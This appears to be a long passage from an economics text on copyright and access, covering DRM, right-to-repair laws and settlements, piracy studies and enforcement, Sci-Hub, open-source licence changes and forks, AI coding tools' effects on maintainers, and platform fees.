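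### Why locks stayed on other goods

Streaming services rent music, and they need digital locks (DRM) because otherwise a subscriber could pay for one month and keep every song. Subscribers mind the locks less than buyers do because they do not expect to keep the music. Most listeners have since moved from buying songs to streaming them, so DRM has returned to music through subscriptions.

Turning a printed novel into a file means scanning several hundred pages, which is harder than copying a CD, so book publishers had more reason than record companies to think that a lock on the file would work. But the science fiction publisher Tor dropped DRM from its e-books in 2012 and reported no discernible increase in piracy a year later. The locks also benefit Amazon, because a reader whose library opens only on Kindles and Kindle apps has a reason to keep buying from it. Apple had a similar advantage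 when songs from iTunes played only on its own portable players, and this was one reason the record companies agreed to let Amazon sell unlocked songs.

Games earn much of their money in the first weeks after release, so a lock can pay for itself even if someone breaks it a few months later. Some publishers remove the lock once sales have slowed, which fits Demsetz's prediction that owners will stop enforcing their rights when enforcement costs more than it earns.

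Locks on devices often have little to do with copying. A lock on the software in a tractor or phone can determine who is able to repair the machine. A tractor is a rival good, and its owner may have paid for it in full, but in 2015 Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, told the Copyright Office that owners received only "an implied license for the life of the vehicle" to use the tractor's software. Control over repairs is a scarce complement of the kind Teece described, and software made that control much cheaper to keep.

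### The right to repair

Deere gave the full version of its diagnostic program to authorised dealers but not to farmers or independent mechanics. Some repairs require software to clear a fault code or to pair a new electronic part with the machine, so a farmer with the right part and tools could still have to wait for a dealer. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Deere under antitrust law, arguing that it had raised repair costs.

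They settled on July 8, 2026. *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers' right to repair* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the terms. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent shops repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, including tools for pairing parts. It must also offer them any new tool once more than half of its dealer locations have it. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere had called the lawsuit baseless and that a separate settlement in April promised farmers $99 million. The July settlement still needed a judge's approval, and FTC records showed the case as pending later in July.

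State repair laws cover more products. They generally require manufacturers to supply parts, manuals and tools. This avoids the federal ban on supplying tools because the manufacturer itself provides them. The Repair Association's *Learn About the Right to Repair* has guides for ten states. Several of the laws are new or have not yet taken effect, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026).

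| State | In force from | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | July 1, 2026 | Only the state attorney general can enforce it |
| Texas | September 1, 2026 | Manufacturers have up to a year after a device's first sale in Texas to supply parts, and may require remote authorisation before a part works |
| Kansas | July 1, 2027 | Covers only equipment made for sale in Kansas from that date |

The Texas law lets a manufacturer sell a part but keep the lock that controls whether it works. Enforcement has also been slow. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports that no state with a right-to-repair law had enforced it when Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, sued three manufacturers in Colorado. One of them, Toast, makes payment terminals for restaurants. Acme says customers could not get the parts, manuals and software they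 needed.

The European Union's right-to-repair rules took effect on July 31, 2026. Cooper (2026), in *The EU's Right to Repair directive kicks in today*, expects them to make repairs much easier "eventually". Manufacturers of listed products, such as washing machines and phones, must repair them at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee runs out. They may not use software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, but protecting intellectual property can count as one.

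### Scores on the five measures

| Measure | E-books, compared with paper books | Music downloads since 2009, compared with CDs | Devices with software, compared with older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Tighter: section 1201 protects the locks, and resale is generally unlawful without permission | Tighter on resale | Tighter under section 1201, with exemptions for many repairs |
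| Contract terms | Tighter, especially for libraries | Somewhat tighter | Tighter: owners get a licence to the software |
| Technical controls | Tighter, except for titles sold without DRM | Little change, since both are unlocked | Tighter, but loosening where repair laws apply |
| Enforcement | Tighter: locks work automatically, and publishers stopped the Internet Archive | Tighter against resale services | Tighter through locks; repair laws seldom enforced |
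| Access and price | Wider for buyers anywhere, but without cheap used copies | Wider: single songs for about a dollar | Narrower for repairs, which the FTC and states say cost farmers more |

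## Did piracy spread access or bring stricter rules?

The last big record companies stopped copy-protecting their downloads in 2009, after listeners had been getting unprotected copies of the same songs for free for ten years. Piracy, the copying and sharing of works without the owner's permission, affects prices because free copies compete with those on sale. It also affects the law, since lost sales give owners a reason to sue copiers and ask for stricter rules.

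### From Napster to ten dollars a month

In June 1999 a college student, Shawn Fanning, released Napster, a program that let people copy songs from one another's computers. The record companies sued in December, and that month a new law raised the maximum damages for deliberate infringement to $150,000 per work. Napster relied on the ruling that had protected Sony's video recorder. But Sony had no contact with its customers after a sale, while Napster ran an index of the songs and could have removed the infringing ones. A federal appeals court ruled against Napster in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), and the service closed that July.

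Its users moved to networks that had no central index. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it promotes its product for that purpose. The record companies also began suing listeners in September 2003. By the time they stopped in 2008, they had pursued about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who refused to settle, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs that cost 99 cents each on iTunes. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that the lawsuits reduced the number of files on offer but left a great many available.

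Cheap legal services arrived after free pirate services. Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003. Spotify, which streams songs for a monthly fee or with advertisements, started in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. By June 2015 five services, including Spotify and Apple Music, offered much the same catalogue for about $10 a month, according to *Reimagining the Living Room* (2016).

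### Did free copies cap the price?

Suppose that taking a free copy of the novel means some trouble for each reader, such as time spent searching, the risk of a virus or a lawsuit, or a bad conscience. No reader will pay the publisher more than avoiding that trouble is worth to them. As before, 20 readers would pay between nothing and $20, copies cost nothing, and the novel costs $60 to write.

| What the trouble is worth to each reader | Best price | Buyers | Publisher's income |
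|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or more | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| $4 | $4 | 16 | $64 |
| $1 | $1 | 19 | $19 |

If piracy forces the price down to $4, the novel gains six readers and the publisher can still cover the cost of writing it, but at $1 nobody would publish it. Lawsuits and site blocking raise the most a publisher can charge by making free copies more troublesome.

Music prices fit fairly well with the idea that free copies hold prices down. Spotify charged Americans $9.99 a month from 2011 until 2023, while consumer prices overall rose by about a third. But competition also held the price down, since several services sold the same songs. Apple could afford to sell songs cheaply because it made its money on music players.

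Netflix raised the price of its main ad-free American plan from $7.99 a month in 2011 to $17.99 in January 2025, although viewers could find free copies of its programmes throughout. An experiment helps to explain this. A large telecommunications company gave a free bundle of film and television channels for 45 days to randomly chosen households that had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* reports that these households were, on average, no less likely to use BitTorrent, although those whose tastes matched the bundle cut their use by 18 percent. The households would have paid at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's American one.

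Netflix could charge several times that because most of its customers were not choosing between paying and copying. If readers willing to pay $10 for the novel would never take a free copy, the best price for them is still $10. Free copies therefore limit prices only when paying customers are also willing to pirate, as many music buyers were after 1999.

### How many sales did file sharing cost?

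Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010. Piracy's share of that decline is hard to estimate because people both buy and download more copies of popular albums, so a simple comparison can make downloading seem to increase sales.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, used German school holidays to estimate how downloads affected album sales, because they expected the holidays to change American downloads without changing American demand for music. German students at home shared more files, so Americans could download them faster. The economists collected records of 1.75 million downloads from two file-sharing servers between September and December 2002 and matched the American downloads to weekly sales of 680 albums. The estimated effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable from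 zero. Even their least precise results ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which was 3 percent of sales and less than a third of the fall in 2002. They also noted that households without a computer had cut their spending on CDs by 43 percent since 1999.

The economist Stan Liebowitz criticized the holiday method in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016). He calculated that German holidays added less than 0.2 percent to the files available to Americans, far too few to affect how much they downloaded. The published figures also implied that German students spent most of their time on holiday, and the two economists had never released their download data. If Liebowitz is right about the 0.2 percent, the holidays provide little evidence for or against an effect of downloads on sales. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales,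 revisited* (2016), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf maintained that piracy had contributed to the decline in sales but was not its main cause. Liebowitz attributes the whole decline to file sharing because he thinks no other explanation fits the data.

Most other researchers have found some loss. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, cite a review of 26 peer-reviewed studies, 23 of which found that piracy reduced sales. The film studios' trade association helps fund their research group. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2015), in *Friends or foes*, pooled results from published articles and working papers and could not rule out that piracy had no effect. Journals may be more willing to publish a clear loss than an unclear result, which would explain part of the difference.

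The same three economists later ran an experiment with 239 books from nine Polish publishers. For a year, an anti-piracy agency had unauthorised copies of a randomly chosen half of the books removed, without telling the publishers which half. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2025), in *Internet “piracy” and book sales*, report that the protected books sold about 5 percent more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they combined their data with earlier estimates, the gain was about 9 percent, but that figure depends on the earlier studies whose reliability is disputed.

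Even studies that find piracy reduces sales do not find that every free copy replaces a sale. In a survey of American college students that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf describe, every five albums downloaded replaced one CD, so the students would not have bought about four of the five. They valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and the ones they had downloaded at $10.66, which was less than a CD usually cost. File sharing therefore probably reduced deadweight loss as well as sales. According to CREATe, a British copyright research centre, one later study found that piracy replaced more sales of books and games than of music and films.

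### Was there less good music?

Lost revenue matters to listeners mainly if musicians and record companies respond by making less good music. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, measured quality in three ways, which he also explained on the economics site VoxEU. He combined 88 critics' lists of the best music, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 greatest albums, and counted how many entries came from each year between 1960 and 2010. The other two measures used radio airplay and sales.

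Old music gets less play than new music, so he first worked out how quickly use normally falls with age. If five-year-old songs usually make up 4 percent of airplay but songs from 2003 made up 5 percent in 2008, then 2003 was a better year for music than most.

None of the measures fell after 2000. The critics' index levelled off after declining in the late 1990s, and both measures of use rose sharply, with the airplay index reaching levels last seen in the 1970s. Waldfogel's explanation is that digital technology cut the cost of making, promoting and distributing music while also cutting revenue, and that independent labels account for a growing share of successful records. This supports Boyle's doubt that cheaper copying calls for stronger rights.

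Piracy may still have harmed music despite these results, since there might have been even more good records if listeners had paid for them. Waldfogel also warns that the results may not extend to works that remain expensive to create. A band can record an album on a laptop, but a film with a large cast still needs a large budget.

### What enforcement achieved

In 2009 France passed a law known as Hadopi, after the agency that ran it. The agency warned Internet customers it caught sharing files, first by e-mail and then by registered letter. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend the customer's connection for up to a month.

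Danaher and colleagues compared weekly iTunes sales in France with sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than they otherwise would have been. Heavily pirated genres, such as rap, gained 30 percent and others 7 percent, which suggests that the anti-piracy law caused the increase. But the rise began in the spring of 2009, when the French press was covering the proposed law heavily, and the agency enforcing it sent no warnings until September 2010. Digital sales were only about a fifth of the French market in 2011, so the gain equaled at most about 4 percent of all music sales. The record companies supplied the data, and their international federation paid one of the economists to present the results.

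*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of French Internet users that found no substantial deterrent effect. The agency watched only file-sharing networks, and people who knew many pirates tended to switch to channels it did not watch. The two studies are compatible if publicity about the law, or about legal services, persuaded casual copiers to start buying while committed ones moved to unwatched channels. By the end of 2013 the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, but only 54 cases had led to legal action. The government abolished suspension as a penalty that year.

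Other countries went after the sites, with mixed results.

| Action | Measured effect on legal sales or use |
|---|---|
| Germany shuts the streaming site kino.to, 2011 | None |
| United States shuts the file-hosting site Megaupload, 2012 | Digital film sales up 6.5 to 8.5 percent |
| Britain blocks one large site, 2012 | Little |
| Britain blocks 19 sites in 2013 and more than 50 in 2014 | Up about 7 to 12 percent |
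| Brazil shuts the streaming site MegafilmesHD, 2015 | Netflix visits up 6 percent |

In Brazil, the site's former users also made 20 percent more visits to similar piracy sites. *Catch Me If You Can*, a study of the German shutdown, calls online enforcement in general rather unsuccessful, partly because users and sites both adapt. The British results suggest that the number of blocked sites matters. When one of many similar sites is blocked, its users can find another in a few minutes, but blocking dozens makes free copies harder to find. In Brazil, students and unemployed people were the least likely to move to Netflix, so for them the shutdown mostly took away a free site.

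### Sci-Hub and the shadow libraries

Piracy widened access most for research papers. Publishers often charge a reader without a subscription $30 or more for one article, although they pay neither the authors nor, usually, the reviewers. Alexandra Elbakyan, a student from Kazakhstan, started Sci-Hub in 2011 to give papers away. In 2018 Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues found that it held 85 percent of all articles published in subscription journals, more than the University of Pennsylvania could offer its staff. Over six months in 2015 and 2016, readers downloaded 28 million papers, according to the journal *Science*. Many of the downloads came from China, India and Iran, but many also came from American and European campuses, where some readers presumably had access already and found Sci-Hub more convenient.

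Courts sided with the publishers. In 2017 an American court awarded Elsevier, the largest of them, $15 million against Sci-Hub, but Elbakyan was beyond the court's reach and the site stayed up. In December 2020 Elsevier and two other publishers sued in India, where Sci-Hub has many users. That suit had more effect than the American judgment even before a Delhi court ordered the site blocked in August 2025, because Sci-Hub largely stopped adding new papers once the suit began.

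Similar book collections, known as shadow libraries, have also survived. Textbook publishers won a $30 million judgment against Library Genesis in 2024 without learning who ran it. American authorities seized Z-Library's web addresses in 2022, but it reappeared at new ones. AI developers have trained models on books from such collections.

Research funders have meanwhile pushed publishers to make papers free. In 2018 a group of mostly European funders announced that the work they paid for would have to be open to everyone on publication. In 2022 the White House told American agencies to end the one-year delay they had allowed publishers before papers became free, and the National Institutes of Health did so in July 2025. Campaigners had set out this movement's aims in Budapest in 2002, so Sci-Hub did not start it. But Sci-Hub may have helped libraries bargain, because a university loses less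 by cancelling a subscription if its researchers can find the papers anyway. The University of California let its Elsevier contract lapse in 2019 and signed a new one in 2021 that also paid for open publication of its researchers' articles.

### Did costlier subscriptions bring piracy back?

Techdirt's *Piracy Is Surging Again Because Streaming Execs Ignored The Lessons* attributes a rise in piracy after 2021 to studios splitting films and programmes among too many services. The London firm MUSO, which counts visits to piracy sites, recorded over 219 billion in 2022. Its later figures imply about 229 billion in 2023.

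Visits have since fallen quickly. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) puts them at 216.3 billion in 2024 and 185.6 billion in 2025.

| | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 83.4 | −13.8% |
| Publishing | 65.8 | −0.9% |
| Film | 16.8 | −30.9% |
| Software | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 8.4 | −40.3% |

MUSO sells anti-piracy services, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a fall. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) reports that monthly visits per Internet user in the European Union fell from 10.2 in 2023 to 9.2 in 2024, but these counts also come from MUSO. Neither set of counts covers viewing through pirate television subscriptions, which sell bundles of channels cheaply, and one visit can mean a single episode or thousands of songs. The industry's Alliance Against Audiovisual Piracy may therefore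 be right that piracy is still growing (Mann, 2025, *AAPA backs EU action on online piracy*), but the visit counts do not show that growth.

There is good evidence that splitting catalogues between streaming services causes some piracy. *Pirate and chill* (Frick, Fletcher and Smith, 2023) reports that when a contract dispute moved a group of films from Netflix to Hulu, searches for illegal streams of them rose by 20 percent compared with films that stayed. But exclusive contracts, which covered 87 percent of the titles studied, cost American households a modest amount, about $24 a year each, according to an estimate described in UCLA Anderson Review.

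The timing fits less well, because piracy fell in 2024 and 2025 while subscriptions were still split and prices were still rising. MUSO says that fragmentation keeps television piracy going, but television visits fell at almost the same rate as the total. It also calls live sport the fastest-growing kind of television piracy. Sport's share rose from 10.3 to 11.6 percent, but the total shrank, so sport visits fell from about 9.9 billion to 9.7 billion.

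The pandemic is a better explanation for some of the earlier rise. In *Digital piracy in times of Covid-19*, a survey of 14 countries, Mazzei, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) found that 6 to 8 percent of people who used illegal sources during the pandemic were new to them, compared with an expected 2 to 3 percent. The newcomers were more likely to have lost income or started working or studying at home. Film piracy may have fallen after 2023 partly because Hollywood strikes left fewer new films to copy.

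Piracy in publishing stayed high because of manga, or Japanese comics. Pirated manga drew about 48 billion visits in 2025, slightly more than in 2024 and more than pirated film, software and music combined. MUSO attributes this to fans translating new chapters faster than publishers do and making them available in more countries. A cheaper subscription would not be enough, because many places have no legal service to subscribe to.

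### Scores on the five measures

| Measure | Music, compared with 1998 | Film and television, compared with 2005 | Research papers, compared with 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Tighter: higher damages, and services liable for promoting infringement | Tighter where courts can order site blocking | Little change in copyright; looser where funders require free copies |
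| Contract terms | Tighter: most listeners now rent | Tighter: more renting and more exclusive titles | Looser where library contracts pay for open publication |
| Technical controls | Looser for downloads, tighter for streams | Tighter | Little change |
| Enforcement | Much tighter until 2008, then looser for listeners | Tighter against sites, seldom against viewers | Tighter in court, with little effect until the Indian case |
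| Access and price | Much wider and cheaper | Wider, but at rising prices and across more services | Much wider, mostly through illegal copies at first |

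## Did open licences keep software and knowledge free to use?

Open-source programmers and Wikipedia's volunteers license their work so that anyone can copy it legally, whereas Sci-Hub's readers copy papers without the owner's permission. These licences have kept a great deal of code and text free for decades. But they cover only the work itself, and since 2018 several companies have tightened the terms on their programs because other firms were making money by running them.

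### How copyleft uses copyright

The simplest way to free a program is to give up the copyright. But a company can then change the program and sell the result as its own closed product, as the Free Software Foundation (2014) explains. Buyers of closed programs usually get only a version that machines can read, without the source code that programmers write and edit.

Richard Stallman, who started the GNU Project in 1983 to write a free operating system, used the GNU General Public License (GPL) to keep software free.

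1. The author writes a program and keeps the copyright, so nobody else may copy or change it without permission.
2. The author gives everyone permission to run, copy, change and sell it.
3. Anyone who distributes a copy, changed or unchanged, must do so under the same licence and supply the source code.
4. People who receive that copy get the same permission on the same condition.
5. Someone who breaks the condition loses the permission and becomes an ordinary infringer, whom the author can sue.

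Copyleft licences such as the GPL depend on copyright. If Congress abolished copyright, companies could sell closed versions of every GPL program. Longer copyright terms make copyleft last longer. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker considers this a problem because the rights will pass to programmers' heirs, who may not care about open source (*The Chardet Controversy*).

Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache, require credit and little else. Companies may put the code into closed products, and many developers accept this because it brings them more users. Robertson (2026) contrasts these licences with copyleft ones in *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* Developers also release some open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on permissive terms.

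Creative Commons, which published its first licences in 2002, did the same for text, pictures and music. An author can require credit, require others to share changed versions on the same terms, forbid commercial use, or forbid changed versions. Wikipedia uses the first two conditions, which together amount to copyleft. The last two restrict how people can use a work that is still free to read. The Free Software Foundation's essay on copyleft, for example, carries a licence that forbids changed versions.

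### Why people and firms contribute

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in *Coase's Penguin* (2002) that volunteers can produce a first copy without exclusive rights through what he called peer production, in which large groups cooperate without prices or managers. It works when a project divides into small pieces that can be joined with little effort. People then pick the tasks that suit them, and each gives up only a little time.

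Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole explained the same behaviour with ordinary economics in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). Open-source code carries its author's name, and employers can read it, so a programmer who works unpaid on a well-known project may gain the respect of other programmers and later get a better job.

Firms contribute because free software raises demand for something they sell. IBM supported the Linux operating system and sold servers and services to people who used it. In the earlier example, a device maker earned $44 when the publisher also charged for the text, and $100 when the text was free. The device maker would therefore gain $56 from a free text, almost as much as the $60 it costs to write a new novel.

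### What open-source software is worth

In 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of widely used open-source software in two ways. Writing the programs again once would cost $4.15 billion, the supply-side value. If each firm that uses a program had to replace it for itself, the total would be $8.8 trillion, the demand-side value. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because code is nonrival, so thousands of firms use what one group wrote. The Stack reports that without open source, firms would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

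The demand-side estimate runs from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending on what programmers are paid. It is a replacement cost, which can far exceed what users would lose without the code. If twenty readers each had to write the novel, they would spend $1,200 in total on a book worth $200 to all of them together. In practice, some would do without it, and a company would write one version and sell it to the rest. The $8.8 trillion is therefore a better measure of how widely firms share the code than of consumer surplus.

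About 5 percent of the developers, some 3,000 people, account for 93 percent of the supply-side value and 96 percent of the demand-side value, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. The many small contributions Benkler describes do exist, but most of the value comes from this small group, so their incentives matter a great deal.

### Hosting, and the companies that changed their licences

The GPL's condition applies when someone distributes a copy. When Stallman wrote it, people used a program by getting a copy, so the condition covered most uses. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) run programs on their own machines and rent out access. Their customers never receive a copy, so the companies can keep their changes to themselves. In 2007, Stallman's foundation released the Affero GPL (AGPL), which closed this gap by extending the condition to software that people use over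 a network. But many popular programs carried permissive licences, which had no such condition.

Small companies wrote several of these programs, gave them away and sold hosting. Suppose a program costs $60 to write, and its author gives the code away and earns $100 from hosting it. A cloud company that never spent the $60 can host the same code and undercut the author until hosting earns almost nothing. The cloud company has the same advantage as other copiers, though it copies the service and has the author's permission to use the code.

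Four companies responded by restricting who could host their software.

| Company and program | Old licence | New licence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database (2018) | AGPL | Server Side Public License (SSPL) | AWS wrote its own compatible service; no return to an open licence by 2025 |
| Elastic, maker of the search engine Elasticsearch (2021) | Apache | SSPL or Elastic's own licence | AWS started a rival version, OpenSearch; Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024 |
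| HashiCorp, maker of Terraform, which sets up cloud servers (2023) | Mozilla Public License | Business Source License | Other firms started OpenTofu; no return by 2025 |
| Redis, a fast in-memory data store (2024) | BSD | SSPL or Redis's own licence | AWS, Google and others backed Valkey; Redis added the AGPL as an option in 2025 |

Under the SSPL, a company that sells the program as a service must also publish the software it uses to run that service, which no large cloud company wants to do. HashiCorp's licence bars competing products, but each version reverts to the old open licence after four years, far sooner than its copyright would expire. Most ordinary users lost little, since they could still run all four programs on their own machines for free.

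Hosts keeping their changes private was only part of the complaint, as MongoDB's case shows. The AGPL already required hosts to publish their changes, but a host that did so could still take MongoDB's customers. The cloud companies were not pure free riders either, since an AWS engineer was one of Redis's core maintainers, who decide which changes go into the program.

Copyleft did not prevent any of this, because it binds everyone except the copyright owner. MongoDB could change its terms because it had asked outside contributors to sign over the rights it needed. Nobody could do the same to Linux, because its copyright belongs to thousands of people who contributed under the GPL. Copyleft therefore protects a program better when many people own its copyright.

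### The forks

Companies could not withdraw the open licence on copies they had already released, so anyone could develop the last open version separately, which programmers call forking. Redis changed its licence on March 20, 2024, and by March 28 former contributors had set up a fork, Valkey, under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A year later Valkey had more than 700 contributors, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*.

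Redis also lost a good deal of free distribution. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) reports that versions of Linux that had included Redis replaced it with Valkey. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of large enterprises using Redis had adopted Valkey or were considering it (DesdeLinux's *Redis is once again free software under the AGPLV3 license*). That figure doesn't show how many had already switched.

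The licence change brought Redis a commercial agreement with Microsoft, according to support.tools' *Redis Is Open Source Again. But Is It Too Late?* Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said the company had achieved its goal, because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt its relationship with its community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, wrote that the SSPL "failed to be accepted by the community", as quoted by Techstrong IT.

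The return was partial. Redis offers the AGPL alongside the restrictive licences, so a cloud company may host the new version if it publishes its changes. Valkey remains under the BSD licence, so Redis can use Valkey's new code, but Valkey's developers cannot add Redis's new code without accepting the AGPL's terms for the combined program.

Forking also protects text. In 2012 many of the volunteer writers of Wikitravel, a company-owned travel guide, became dissatisfied with how the company ran it. The guide's Creative Commons licence allowed them to copy the articles to Wikivoyage, a sister site of Wikipedia. The company kept the Wikitravel name and web address.

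Open licences prevented enclosure of the code in these cases. Anyone can still run Valkey, OpenSearch or OpenTofu, and companies that tightened their terms soon faced free competitors built from their own code. But the forks of Redis and Elasticsearch survived largely because AWS and other cloud companies paid people to maintain them, and those companies sell hosting. Their customers depend on the host's prices and terms, and moving a large database elsewhere is expensive. The remaining control is therefore mostly over hosting and distribution, as Teece's theory of complements predicts. This falls short of a second enclosure, because customers can still run the programs themselves. A program that no large firm needs would be much less likely to have a lasting fork.

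### What AI coding tools have done to maintainers

Programmers now often ask an AI agent for a feature, and the agent picks and installs the open-source packages. The programmer may never read a package's documentation or learn who wrote it. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue that this cuts off the attention many maintainers rely on to earn a living. Their example is Tailwind, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent.

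In their model, if 70 percent of users go through AI tools and only the rest bring in any income, a maintainer's income per user falls by 70 percent. On their assumptions, AI also makes new software 12 percent cheaper to write, which would offset only an 11 percent fall in income. Fewer people then write and share programs, and users end up worse off despite the better tools.

The result depends on the source of income. By the paper's calculation, the supply of software would hold up if at least 84 percent of income did not depend on direct use, as with grants or contracts with large firms. Large enterprises already made up over 69 percent of the market for open-source services in 2022, so the danger is greatest for small projects that rely on visitors for income. The 12 percent saving also looks low now that agents can rewrite whole programs.

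AI has also weakened the reputational reward for contributing. Lerner and Tirole's argument depends on contributions being hard to fake. Neil (2026), a maintainer, complains in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that people trying to impress recruiters can now have an AI find projects, find faults in them and propose fixes.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed changes (pull requests) that maintainers had marked as AI "slop". They found 1,786, and the monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42 percent of the total. The search relied on titles and labels, so it missed slop that maintainers closed without comment.

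Quality may be improving faster than these complaints suggest. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program, estimates that about 80 percent of the changes he receives involve AI, and says the fixes are now mostly close to right (de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*). But people still have to review them. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors who sent more than ten changes in a day to the database project he helps run. The project now limits how many open changes each person may have. He used to favour newcomers because the project needed programmers, but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software.

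Some open-source projects now limit outside contributions. In February 2026 GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026)). The drawing tool tldraw refuses outside changes, and its maintainers use their own agents instead, as MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome*. Open Source Says No, a site that tracks such policies, listed 22 projects in November 2026 that ban AI-generated contributions. These limits don't breach the projects' licences, which cover what people may do with the code and leave maintainers to run the project. The code is as free to use as before, but fewer outsiders can help write it.

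### Rewriting a program to escape its licence

Copyright protects a program's text, not its function, so anyone could always write a new program that did the same thing and license it as they liked. Copyleft worked in practice because complying was easier than rewriting, and AI has made rewriting easier.

In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains a text-processing library called chardet, released a version that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten. He moved it from the LGPL, a milder form of copyleft, to the MIT licence. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainers had seen the old code and had no right to change its terms. Blanchard replied that a plagiarism detector had found less than 1.3 percent similarity. Corbet points out in *The relicensing of chardet* (2026) that an AI can easily produce code in a different style, so new code can get a low score and still be based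 on the old. Meeker thinks the release was probably lawful, because nobody had identified copied expression in it.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether a low similarity score shows that code was written independently. They told AI agents to rewrite six copyleft projects with the original open throughout. In one set of runs, the agents took a median of 18 minutes to produce a first draft. Of 54 complete redesigns, 42 scored below 25 percent similarity, and 34 of those also passed tests that compared their behaviour with the original's. Identical instructions often produced scores on both sides of the 25 percent line. A low score therefore cannot show that the rewriter never saw the original.

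*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that most maintainers could not afford to sue a large company even if a court might side with them. Closed programs are less exposed to cheap rewriting because rivals cannot read their source code, so it weakens copyleft more than trade secrecy. Meeker doubts that firms will rush to rewrite programs, because a rewritten program has to win users' trust and needs maintenance, which usually costs more than obeying the licence.

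Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Apple's computers, reached the opposite conclusion to Blanchard. In November 2026 it began moving all its code from MIT to the GPL, after finding that people had published its unfinished work without credit or had used AI to disguise where it came from (Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026)). Removing the credit already breached the MIT licence. The GPL also requires anyone who distributes the code to publish the source, which makes copying easier to detect, but it can't stop a rewrite that a court treats as a new work. The change also creates a problem for OpenBSD, another free operating system, which relies on Asahi's code to start on Apple machines and whose developers prefer permissive licences.

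### Scores on the five measures

| Measure | Open-source programs, compared with closed ones | The four programs that changed licence, compared with 2017 | Creative Commons works, compared with ordinary copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Same copyright, and copyleft relies on it | No change | Same copyright |
| Contract terms | Much looser | Tighter for rival hosts, then partly looser at Elastic and Redis | Looser, least so where authors forbid changes or commercial use |
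| Technical controls | None on the code; hosts control their own services | Little change | Usually none |
| Enforcement | Rare, and harder now that AI can rewrite code | Aimed at competing hosts | Rare |
| Access and price | Free to run, but since 2025 harder for some outsiders to contribute to | Still free to run, with open forks of three of the four | Free to read and share |

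## Who earned the money once copies cost almost nothing?

In 2000 record companies made almost all their money from discs and tapes. In 2024 they earned $29.6 billion, less than in 2000 after inflation, and 69 percent of it came from streaming services, which sell access to a catalogue. Cloud companies had built a similar business by hosting free software. When anyone can copy a product, it is easier to charge for the place where people find, run or pay for it than for the copy itself. Economists call a company that runs such a place a platform, because it connects two groups, such as app developers and phone owners.

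| Platform | Share of sales it keeps |
|---|---|
| Apple's App Store, standard American rate | 30%, or 15% for small developers and for subscriptions after the first year |
| Amazon's e-book store, 70 percent royalty plan | 30% |
| YouTube, long videos | 45% of advertising income |
| Music streaming services in Britain | About 30% |
| Amazon's marketplace for other sellers | Usually 8 to 15%, or close to half with warehousing and advertising |

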